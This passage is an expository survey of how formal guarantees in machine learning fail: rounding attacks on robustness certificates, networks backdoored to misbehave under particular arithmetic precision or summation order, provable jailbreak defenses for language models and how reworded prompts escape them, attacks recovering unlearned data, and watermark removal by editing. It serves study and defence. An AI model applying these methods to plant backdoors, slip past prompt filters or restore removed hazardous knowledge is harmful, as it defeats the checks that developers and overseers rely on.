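Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting A-Round Guarantees* that an attacker can find adversarial examples that certificates miss. They moved each input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many versions that differed only in the last digits. One handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, but a change of length 333.6087764918924 altered its label.

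The computer also rounds the length of the change, so the changed input may actually lie outside the region. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways. The lenient count accepts the length that ordinary software calculates, while the strict count uses an upper bound on the true length. According to the proofs, the success rate should be zero on either count.

| Classifier | Success rate, lenient count | Success rate, strict count |
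|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Support vector machines on MNIST | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Neural network on MNIST | 15.83% | Not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because the computer rounds the radius up about half the time. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between two groups. Jin and colleagues trained 45 of them, one for each pair of digits. The lenient attack worked at least once on 44, and the strict attack worked on 11.

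For the neural network, the researchers first found an adversarial image, then asked an exact verifier to certify a region around the original image that reached the adversarial one. The verifier wrongly certified this region for 1,531 of 9,671 images. The researchers also report success rates of up to 21% against randomised smoothing when only 100 noisy copies voted. With 10,000 copies the rate fell to about 5%, so much of the 21% probably came from chance in the voting rather than from rounding.

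Violations in the thirteenth decimal place do little harm by themselves, because an attacker who can make a change of length 333.6087764918924 can usually make a slightly longer one, which the certificate does not cover. But with very large inputs and very small weights, Jin and colleagues produced rounding errors of around 1,000 in the radius, so a developer cannot fix the problem by subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius.

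Floating-point error also depends on the software that runs the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed pictures until an exact verifier could only just certify them, then looked for adversarial examples at the edge of the certified region. They ran each network with five standard programs for convolution, the main operation in many image networks. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 25 of 32 pictures with one program and only 6 with another, using the same weights.

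### Networks that behave differently on another computer

Because of these differences between programs, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a mathematical function with exact numbers. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of the outputs the network can produce on the computer that runs it. Graphics processors often split a sum into parts and combine them in an order that varies from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs.

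A verifier can handle rounding carefully and still lack practical soundness. Consider

*½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³.*

Adding from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2. A verifier that follows this order and tracks the rounding error will correctly prove that the mathematical answer is 2. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each half as it adds it, and gets 0.

Szász and colleagues used sums like this to build backdoors into a digit classifier. They added a few neurons that calculate a sum whose result depends on how the computer does the arithmetic, and the network gives wrong labels when the result has a certain value. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. In another, the backdoor depended on the order of addition. On the same graphics processor and software, this version's accuracy was 0.11% when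 it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. In every configuration, the verifier certified some images for a network with a backdoor triggered by a numerical precision different from the verifier's. All ten also missed a backdoor triggered by adding numbers in a few rare orders, although none of the study's eight computing environments triggered it.

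To install such a backdoor, an attacker must choose the network's weights and know something about the computer that will run the network. The threat is still realistic for a company that downloads a network from a stranger and uses a verifier to decide whether to trust it, the situation Jia and Rinard describe. Testing the network on the computer that will run it would reveal an accuracy of 0.11%, but a backdoor that affected only a few inputs could go unnoticed.

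### How far the repairs reach

Jin and colleagues propose calculating the certificate with intervals, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up. One third, for example, becomes a tiny interval that contains it. The program then reports the lower end of the radius interval. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded, even on the lenient count. They prove that the method works for any certificate built from operations that have interval versions, but they tested it only on linear classifiers.

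Outward rounding accounts for rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic, but not in the network's unless the verifier also imitates how the network runs. According to Szász and colleagues, interval calculations are practically sound if they follow the precision, rounding rules and order of addition of a deterministic computer. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that every program can round away its errors and reach the same result. This requires a different kind of network, and researchers know less about making such networks robust.

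A certifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that other researchers published in 2021. This certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink as the picture changes. A picture passes at distance r if the winning label's lead over every rival is greater than L × r. If the certifier underestimates L, it issues false certificates.

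The program underestimated L for networks with very small weights in one layer, because it added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues shrank the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and enlarged those in the next, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test digits it had certified. This attack requires control of the weights. Exploiting a second error required only a specially chosen input, because the program certified, at any distance, any input that gave all the labels equal scores.

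The replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. The new certifier uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no uncontrolled rounding, and it approaches L from above instead of from below. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test digits at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old program. Calculating L took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which certifying each picture took about eight milliseconds.

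The specification still describes a network that calculates with exact numbers. Murray, one of the designers, later found false certificates from the verified program and reported them in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). For three normally trained networks, they occurred only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally use, a search found no adversarial example for any certified test image.

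A malicious supplier could do more. Murray added a million to the value of every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. But 32-bit numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so the computer rounds away much of the detail before the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at a distance of 0.3. Murray found an adversarial example within that distance for 24 of them. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

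Murray's repair subtracts two limits on the network's rounding error from the winning label's lead:

*lead − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.*

E₁ limits the error on the original picture, and E₂ limits it on any picture within distance r. Both are needed because L applies only to the exact network. The proof uses E₁ to get from the computed lead on the original picture to the exact lead, L to allow for the change in the picture, and E₂ to get back to the computed lead on the altered picture. For example, if the lead is 0.50, L is 1, r is 0.3 and the error limits are 0.05 and 0.06, then 0.09 is left and the picture passes.

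The error limits apply to any order of addition, which removes one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited, although the machine-checked proof covers only one order. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard distances for the maliciously altered networks. For unaltered networks, the share of test inputs certified varied. The table gives this share, counting inputs whether or not the label was right.

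| Data | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The measurements in the last column come from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. Comparing the two runs gives the actual rounding error on each picture, which is usually much smaller than the worst case. The drop is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the certified distance. A network with the same architecture that reads handwritten characters lost only 1.16 points.

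Murray checked the mathematics by machine but wrote the certifier in unverified Python. Developers can therefore choose between the 2025 certifier, which has verified code but assumes an idealised network, and the 2026 one, which models a realistic network but has unverified code. Both handle only simple, fully connected networks. The newer method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large language models, and it doesn't cover the specialised operations that many graphics processors use.

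### True certificates for wrong labels

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate covers only its own region. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered pictures enough to move them well outside the certified region, but in ways that were hard for a person to notice. The changes were smooth and mostly made areas lighter or darker without altering their colour, and the pictures still looked natural. In one example, the network classified an altered picture of a black swan as a hook.

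The altered pictures also received certificates. A deployed system has only the altered picture, so it certifies the region around that one. The certificate correctly shows that every picture within the radius gets the same label. It rules out tampering with the label only if the attacker moved the picture by less than the radius. Ghiasi and colleagues moved it further and chose a point deep inside the region of a wrong label, where certificates are strong.

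The less restricted version of their attack on randomised smoothing succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture for which the classifier gave an answer. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the altered pictures and 0.47 for the unaltered ones. On ImageNet, the wrong labels had weaker certificates than the right ones at the two higher noise levels, but the attack there tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels.

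The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. Among the smaller networks trained for changes of 8/255, an average of 33% of altered pictures received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% of unaltered pictures received the right label with one. The attacker needs to know the network's weights but doesn't need to change them.

A certificate on an incoming picture is therefore poor evidence that the label is right, as Ghiasi and colleagues also conclude. They note that the certificates themselves remain valid. None of this refutes the networks' certified accuracy, which concerns small changes to test pictures.

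### Regions that contain a different right answer

Widening the region would catch more of these changes, but a region can be too wide. Suppose two pictures with different correct labels are a distance d apart. The picture halfway between them is within d/2 of both. No network can have valid certificates of that radius for both correct labels, because it would have to give the halfway picture two labels.

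The limit is easy to reach with handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each one by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. A network therefore can't be certified on both a 3 and an 8, because it would have to give that square both labels.

A certified prediction can be wrong even when no certificates contradict each other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within the range a network was provably robust to. The network kept the original label, as its certificate guaranteed, so it was wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this mistake.

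Certified accuracy counts these cases as successes because it assumes the right label is the same throughout the region. A higher certified accuracy at a large radius can therefore mean a worse classifier. No proof about the network can establish that people would give every picture in the region the same label, so a developer needs to check this before choosing a radius.

### Certificates for prompts

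A few defences for language models also come with certificates. These certificates cover changes to the text of a prompt, usually a string of characters that an attacker adds to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence that uses a filter to classify prompts as safe or harmful. In its simplest form, it deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. The defence is therefore certain to block the prompt if the filter flags the original.

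With d = 20, this takes 21 checks. Covering three added tokens scattered anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks. More checks also create more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

The proof requires the original request to remain in the prompt word for word. If the attacker rewords it, deleting tokens will not recover a version that the filter is known to flag. The filter might still recognise the new wording, but that depends on its accuracy, which the certificate does not guarantee. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on the plain harmful requests used in the test.

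*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. If most of the responses are harmless, the system returns one of those. The guarantee assumes that the attacker's added string stops working once at least k of its characters change. Suppose k is 5 and the attacker adds 100 characters to a 100-character request. If the defence changes 20 characters in each copy, more than 99% of the copies will have at least five changes in the added string, so the system will almost certainly return a harmless response.

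The premise that altering some characters breaks an attack depends on the attack, so the defender cannot make it true. It is plausible for apparent gibberish that a computer has optimised character by character. A reworded request is much less fragile, because a model can usually understand a sentence with some misspelled words. If the model would answer the reworded request, it may well answer most of the altered copies too.

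Two studies from 2025 tried to improve on this guarantee. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, dropped the assumption that an attack always fails after k changes and instead assumed a limit on how often it still succeeds. They applied this to reworded requests as well as optimised strings. The new assumption is easier to satisfy, but someone has to estimate the limit from known attacks, and a later attack may exceed it.

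In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues calculated what any attacker could achieve against defences that randomise the prompt, whatever the method of attack. For one such defence, the certificates covered changes to about two tokens on average, or an added string of about six tokens, which is less than rewording a single sentence usually changes.

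A certificate for reworded requests would need a precise rule for deciding which requests have the same meaning. Any such rule would become a premise of the proof, and an attacker could look for harmful wordings that the rule leaves out.

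## Unlearning that is proved and data that can still be recovered

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, and one patient then asks it to delete theirs. Deleting the record from the database doesn't remove its influence on the model's parameters. Machine unlearning is meant to remove that influence from the trained model. Some methods come with proofs, yet researchers have recovered deleted data without finding a mistake in any of the proofs.

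### Exact and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the deleted records, so those records have no influence on the new model. But retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute.

Certified unlearning accepts a small statistical difference in return for a lower cost. Let A be the training program, D the full dataset, F the records to forget, and U the unlearning program. In the definition that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is some reference program R, which never sees F, such that for every D, every F and every set S of possible models,

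*Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,*

and the same is true with the two probabilities exchanged. The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, but it protects only the deleted records, so U can use the others freely. Retraining achieves ε = δ = 0.

### Noisy fine-tuning, step by step

Koloskova and colleagues unlearn by continuing to train the model on the remaining records while adding noise:

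1. **Shrink.** If the model's list of parameters is longer than C₀, scale it down to that length.
2. **Train.** Compute a gradient on the remaining records only, clip it to length C₁, multiply it by a step size γ and subtract it from the parameters.
3. **Add noise.** Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
4. **Repeat.** Do steps 2 and 3 T times, then train normally on the remaining records to restore accuracy.

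The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one starting from the hospital's model and the other from a model that never saw the deleted record. After the first step the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, however the hospital trained its model. Each later step can push them apart by at most another 2γC₁, because clipping limits both gradients. The noise therefore has to hide a known distance, and the hospital can calculate how much it needs:

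*σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).*

For example, if C₀ and C₁ are 1, γ is 0.01, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, a single step requires σ ≈ 10.3. With 100 steps, σ falls to about 2.0 per step. Beyond 100 steps, σ rises again because the additional gradient steps can make the two runs diverge further.

The proof, unlike most earlier ones, makes no assumption about the shape of the loss function, which measures the model's error. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. The loss of an ordinary neural network does not have this shape. The paper's method lets a company that no longer has its training data use similar data instead, adding more noise the more the two datasets differ. Its proof relies on the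 exact difference, but in practice the company has to estimate it, so the true ε could be higher than the stated one.

The guarantee for noisy fine-tuning still requires that the noise be fresh and of the right size, and that the gradients not use any deleted record. Koloskova and colleagues also assume that when people make several deletion requests, they do not choose them in response to earlier versions of the model.

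They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of the data at ε = 1. Reaching 40% accuracy took 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and reaching 50% took 23 instead of 30. The advantage was smaller when they used a large public network and unlearned only the layers on top of it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, their method needed 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy and retraining needed 34.

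Differential privacy would make the unlearning step unnecessary, since the original model would already reveal little about any one record. But its guarantee weakens for groups of records. On CIFAR-100, a model trained with enough noise to extend the guarantee to the whole deleted set never exceeded 20% accuracy, even at ε = 50.

### The choice of reference model

The definition requires only that some reference program R exists. R could simply retrain the model without the deleted records, but the retrained model would have no added noise, so it would be easy to tell from a noisy unlearned one. Many definitions therefore have R also apply the unlearning program U to the retrained model, with nothing to delete, so that both models end up with the same kind of noise. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use this version, as do Basaran and colleagues.

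The drawback is that the reference model may be useless. A program that sets every parameter to zero satisfies the definition perfectly, because the result is the same with or without the patient's record. The certificate limits what is left of the deleted data, but it doesn't guarantee that the hospital gets the model retraining would have produced.

In June 2026, Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose that an unlearning program U had a proof that worked for every training program. Gunn imagines a training program that behaves normally unless the data include one particular record, say that of a fictitious patient. If they do, it returns a blank model. Now compare two cases:

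- The fictitious patient is not in the data. The program trains a normal model, and the hospital deletes one real patient.
- The fictitious patient is in the data. The program returns a blank model, and the hospital deletes both the real patient and the fictitious one.

The same records remain in both cases, so both results must be close to the same reference model, and so to each other. But in the second case U had only a blank model, so it makes no material use of the trained model in the first case either. Gunn calls such methods "re-training in disguise". An unlearning method that does benefit from the existing model needs a proof that depends on how that model was trained.

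This applies to noisy fine-tuning, whose proof covers any training program. At ε = 1, Gunn's argument allows probabilities in the two cases to differ by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. So if the unlearned model does something almost every time, a model that started from a blank would do it at least 13% of the time.

In one published run, the original model may have contributed very little to the accuracy regained after unlearning. Koloskova and colleagues report that 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, but that normal training then overtook retraining within about one pass through the data. They conclude that useful information survived in the parameters. With the settings they give, however, an extra term in each step also halved every parameter, so 30 steps reduced the original values to about a billionth of their size. The noise added in a single step had a typical length of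 35, while the whole original model had a length of at most 20. Part of the advantage over retraining may have come from a different random starting point.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

All these definitions concern the new model by itself. An attacker who kept a copy of the old one can compare the two.

The simplest example is an average. A hospital publishes the average age of 100 patients, which is 50. One patient asks for deletion, and the average of the remaining 99 is 49.788. The ages added up to 5,000 before and 4,929 afterwards, so the patient was 71. Neither average reveals the age by itself, but someone who has both can work it out even though the hospital deleted the record perfectly.

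Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, extended this calculation to linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a person by a weight and adding up the results. If β⁺ is the list of weights before the deletion and β⁻ the list after full retraining, then

*C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α · x,*

where x is the deleted person's list of features, α is a single unknown number, and C is a table that describes how the features vary together in the training data. The attacker doesn't have the training data but can estimate C from other people in the same population. Most such models also give everyone an extra feature that always equals 1. Dividing the result by its entry for that feature removes α and leaves the person's own features.

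They tested the attack on US census survey data from three states, using half of each dataset to train the models and the other half as the attacker's public sample. They deleted each person's record in turn, retrained the model and reconstructed the deleted record almost perfectly. A strong membership inference attack on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing, so nearly all of the risk to these people came from asking for deletion.

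The attack also recovered recognisable pictures from simple image classifiers. It is less exact for nonlinear models, because the formula is then an approximation, and the experiments did not include deep networks trained from scratch. Attackers do not always need access to the parameters. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that someone who can only query the two versions can completely recover a deleted example from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example.

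Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, applied the same idea to language models. They fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on a set of documents. For exact unlearning, they went back to the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it again without a tenth of the documents. The attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and tries to reproduce the rest, scoring each possible next token by

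*p_new · (p_old / p_new)^w,*

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two models and w is a number above 1. Suppose a deleted medical note continues with "diabetes". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.35 and "diabetes" 0.30, while the new one gives them 0.35 and 0.10. The old model alone would produce the wrong word. With w = 2, "diabetes" scores 0.9 and "asthma" only 0.35, because deleting the note made "diabetes" much less likely.

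The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attack completed word for word.

| Documents | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

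The first column of results shows that the deletion worked as promised, because someone with only the new model recovers almost none of the deleted data. For Llama2-7B on MUSE, most of the leakage comes from the old model, and publishing the new one adds only about five points. For Phi-1.5 on the same documents, publishing the new model more than doubles the leakage. The threat is realistic for models with published weights, because people keep the versions they download.

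Certified unlearning does not prevent these attacks, even when ε and δ are zero, because it does not limit what someone can learn from the two models together. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which does limit this if the developer trains both models with it. The two models' ε values then add up.

### Deletion requests chosen after seeing the model

People often ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) showed that such requests can violate a premise of the proof.

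SISA is a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining, as long as nobody used information about the split to choose which records to delete.

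Their counterexample uses a dataset with two copies of every record, three shards, and models that only memorise. Each model gives the right label for records in its own shard and a meaningless answer for any others. The vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, as they are for about two-thirds of the records. An attacker asks the developer to delete every record that the vote gets right. In each remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so two of the three models have never seen them and accuracy falls to zero. Full retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two-thirds right. This difference reveals which method the developer used, and the guarantee rules out any such difference.

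In a subtler attack on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained SISA on three image datasets, with two or six shards, and published the models. Networks tend to be most confident about their own training data, so the attacker guessed that each picture belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. The attacker then asked to delete every picture assigned by this guess to the first half of the shards. After full retraining, the models from those shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time. With SISA, the frequency was measurably different, which refutes the claim of perfect deletion for such requests.

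Gupta and colleagues also proved that the guarantee survives if the published outputs are differentially private with respect to the random split, rather than the data. They acknowledge that the theorem's constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise than the theorem requires defeated the attack with a modest loss of accuracy, but a more sophisticated attack might still succeed. Methods that draw all their randomness after receiving the request do not have this problem.

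People can also choose deletion requests that harm others. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attacker who looks for entities, such as people or brands, whose representations inside a language model overlap with those of a target. The attacker asks the developer to delete these entities, and deleting them also makes the model worse at answering questions about the target. The developer checks only the entities named in the request and concludes that nothing went wrong.

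### Recognising altered copies of deleted pictures

A model can appear to have forgotten a picture but still recognise a slightly altered copy. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) say that an unlearned model has residual knowledge of a picture if it classifies an altered copy correctly while a model retrained without the picture gets that copy wrong. On CIFAR-10, with changes of size about 0.03, more than 7% of the deleted pictures left residual knowledge.

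A model can still recognise altered copies of deleted pictures after unlearning that is certified with ε or δ above zero. The certificate limits how much the probability of producing any given model can differ between unlearning and retraining, but an unlearned model and a retrained one can still disagree about particular inputs. Common tests miss the disagreement because they use only the original pictures. Hsu and colleagues reduce the problem with extra fine-tuning that penalises the model for recognising altered copies.

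They also prove that some disagreement is inevitable for inputs with many dimensions, but the theorem is weak at the usual settings. The lower bound on the probability of disagreement is about 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is roughly three in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and it falls to zero when ε and δ are both zero. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

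The measured 7% is better evidence, but it needs a baseline. Two models retrained without the deleted data, using different random seeds, can also disagree about an altered picture, so only disagreement beyond that level suggests that some trace of the deleted data remains. The test also requires a retrained model for comparison, which an auditor may have but an attacker usually won't.

### Relearning attacks on language models

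Most unlearning methods for language models have no certificate. Koloskova and colleagues say their method becomes harder to use as the number of parameters grows, because it adds noise to every parameter and the total noise increases. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), full erasure is so hard to guarantee that many methods only try to stop the model from producing the unwanted text.

A relearning attack briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to test whether the knowledge is still there. A common target is RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal representation of unwanted text towards a random direction. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on questions about these subjects, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained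 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general performance, so a low recovery figure is reassuring only if the model still works.

Good unlearning scores before an attack do not predict how well a model will resist it. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that had a leakage score of 0.01 on one test, where seven rival methods scored between 0.6 and 1.8. Its results still worsened when the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the forgotten data. In a similar test, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with common methods relearned the data quickly, while a retrained model resisted relearning best.

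These two attacks give the model the deleted data again, so some of the recovery is ordinary learning, but the retrained model's slower recovery suggests that the others had kept something. Attacks that use different data provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on material from one hazardous subject, biology or cybersecurity, also restored forgotten knowledge of the other. Biology texts do not teach cybersecurity, so the model must have retained that knowledge.

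Researchers disagree about how closely new training data must relate to forgotten content to restore it. *BLUR* (2025) reports that harmless general text revived some biosecurity knowledge, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data can bring back forgotten content. *Beyond Forgetting*, however, found that unrelated samples restored nothing.

At least one method has done better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget five topics and then retaught it two of them. The model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a related test, the recovery score of an earlier method designed to resist such attacks rose to 58%. The result covers a small set of facts and the attacks the method's designers chose to run.

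### Deleting records and removing a capability

Companies also use unlearning to make models safer, for example by removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This is a different goal from deleting records, because a model may learn the same thing from other data. If the hospital deletes one diabetic patient's record, its model should still predict diabetes using what it learned from other patients. If a developer deletes one paper on a dangerous virus, the model may still work out much of its content from textbooks and related papers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes the information a model observed in its training data from the latent information it can derive, and argues that policymakers often expect methods aimed at one to control the other.

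A certificate cannot show that a dangerous capability is gone, because it only compares the unlearned model with one trained without the deleted records. If that reference model has the capability, the unlearned model is likely to have it too, and the smaller ε is, the closer the match must be.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. They took a CIFAR-10 network retrained from scratch without one of the ten classes, so it never gave that label. They ran five pictures of the missing class through it, averaged its internal representations of them, and used the average to set the weights for the missing label. Without further training, the network recognised 58.7% of that class's pictures, and its accuracy on the other classes fell by only 0.14 points. With ten classes missing from CIFAR-100, the figure was 44.6%. The features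 a network learns from other classes are enough to group pictures of a class it has never seen.

They also designed an unlearning method that scatters the representations of the missing class, which reduced recognition after the attack to 0.24%. The resulting network resists the attack far better than the retrained one, so the two are measurably different. A developer who wants to remove a capability would prefer the new method, but one who has promised that the model will behave as if it had never seen the pictures should prefer retraining.

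For language models, the nearest equivalent of exact unlearning is to filter the unwanted documents out before training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training data and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. They then fine-tuned it on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 100,000 tokens, or about 0.0005% of the number used in the original training. Applying RMU, an unlearning method, to the filtered model raised the figure to 150,000.

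Active suppression worked much better than filtering alone. Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model's general performance hardly changed. A few months earlier, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) had suggested that this kind of training might help, citing the "persistent struggles" of methods that developers apply after training. But 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of text, and no proof rules out a better attack that needs less.

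*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports much better results for filtering. Its filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods. The two studies removed different knowledge and measured recovery differently, which may explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, without learning enough medicine to answer questions.

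Defenders of exact unlearning can reply that it is meant to remove records, not capabilities. A patient who asks for erasure has a claim to their own record, but not to what the model learns about the same disease from other patients' records. On this view, retraining without the record fulfils a legal duty to delete even if the model makes the same predictions as before. Gupta and colleagues quote 2020 draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which said that erasure "may not be possible without re-training the model" or deleting it altogether. They also note that regulators had not settled when a trained model counts as containing personal data.

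The reply is convincing for the patient's record, although old copies of the model remain a risk despite the duty to delete. It is no use to a developer who has promised that a model cannot help with a dangerous task. That developer has to test the capability itself, including after fine-tuning, because the model may still be able to do the task even when deletion is perfectly certified.

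## Watermarks with proofs and the attacks that remove them

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds to a model's text or images so that a detector with the right key can recognise them as the model's output. For example, a university could use the detector to look for essays that students got from a chatbot.

Researchers have tried to prove four properties of watermarks, and a scheme can have some of them without the others.

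| Property | Guarantee | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | The detector almost never flags text from elsewhere | Text whose author had no access to the key or to marked text |
| Undetectability | Nobody can tell marked output from ordinary output | People without the key and with realistic computing power, however many outputs they see |
| Robustness | The detector still recognises marked output after editing | Edits up to a stated limit |
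| Unforgeability | Nobody can write flagged text that differs greatly from everything the model gave them | People who study marked output and can use the detector |

Papers on watermarking call a scheme with few false alarms "sound", which has nothing to do with the soundness of a verifier.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list scheme, which many later papers attack or build on. It adds three steps before the model chooses each token:

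1. **Seed.** The program turns the previous token into an apparently random number with a hash function.
2. **Split.** It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A share γ of the tokens is green.
3. **Favour.** It adds a constant to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.

A detector that knows the hash function can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

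*z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).*

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. Suppose an essay has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and γ is one half. Chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z ≈ 4.2. A detector with a threshold of 4 flags this essay, and its theoretical false-alarm rate is about 3 in 100,000.

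Now suppose the student keeps the first half and writes the second half without help. The first 100 tokens still contain about 65 green ones and the new 100 contain about 50, so z falls to about 2.1 and the essay passes. A threshold of 2 would catch it, but would also flag about 2.3% of innocent essays. Replacing 100 tokens scattered through the text lowers z further, to about 1.1, because each token's green list depends on the token before it and only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive.

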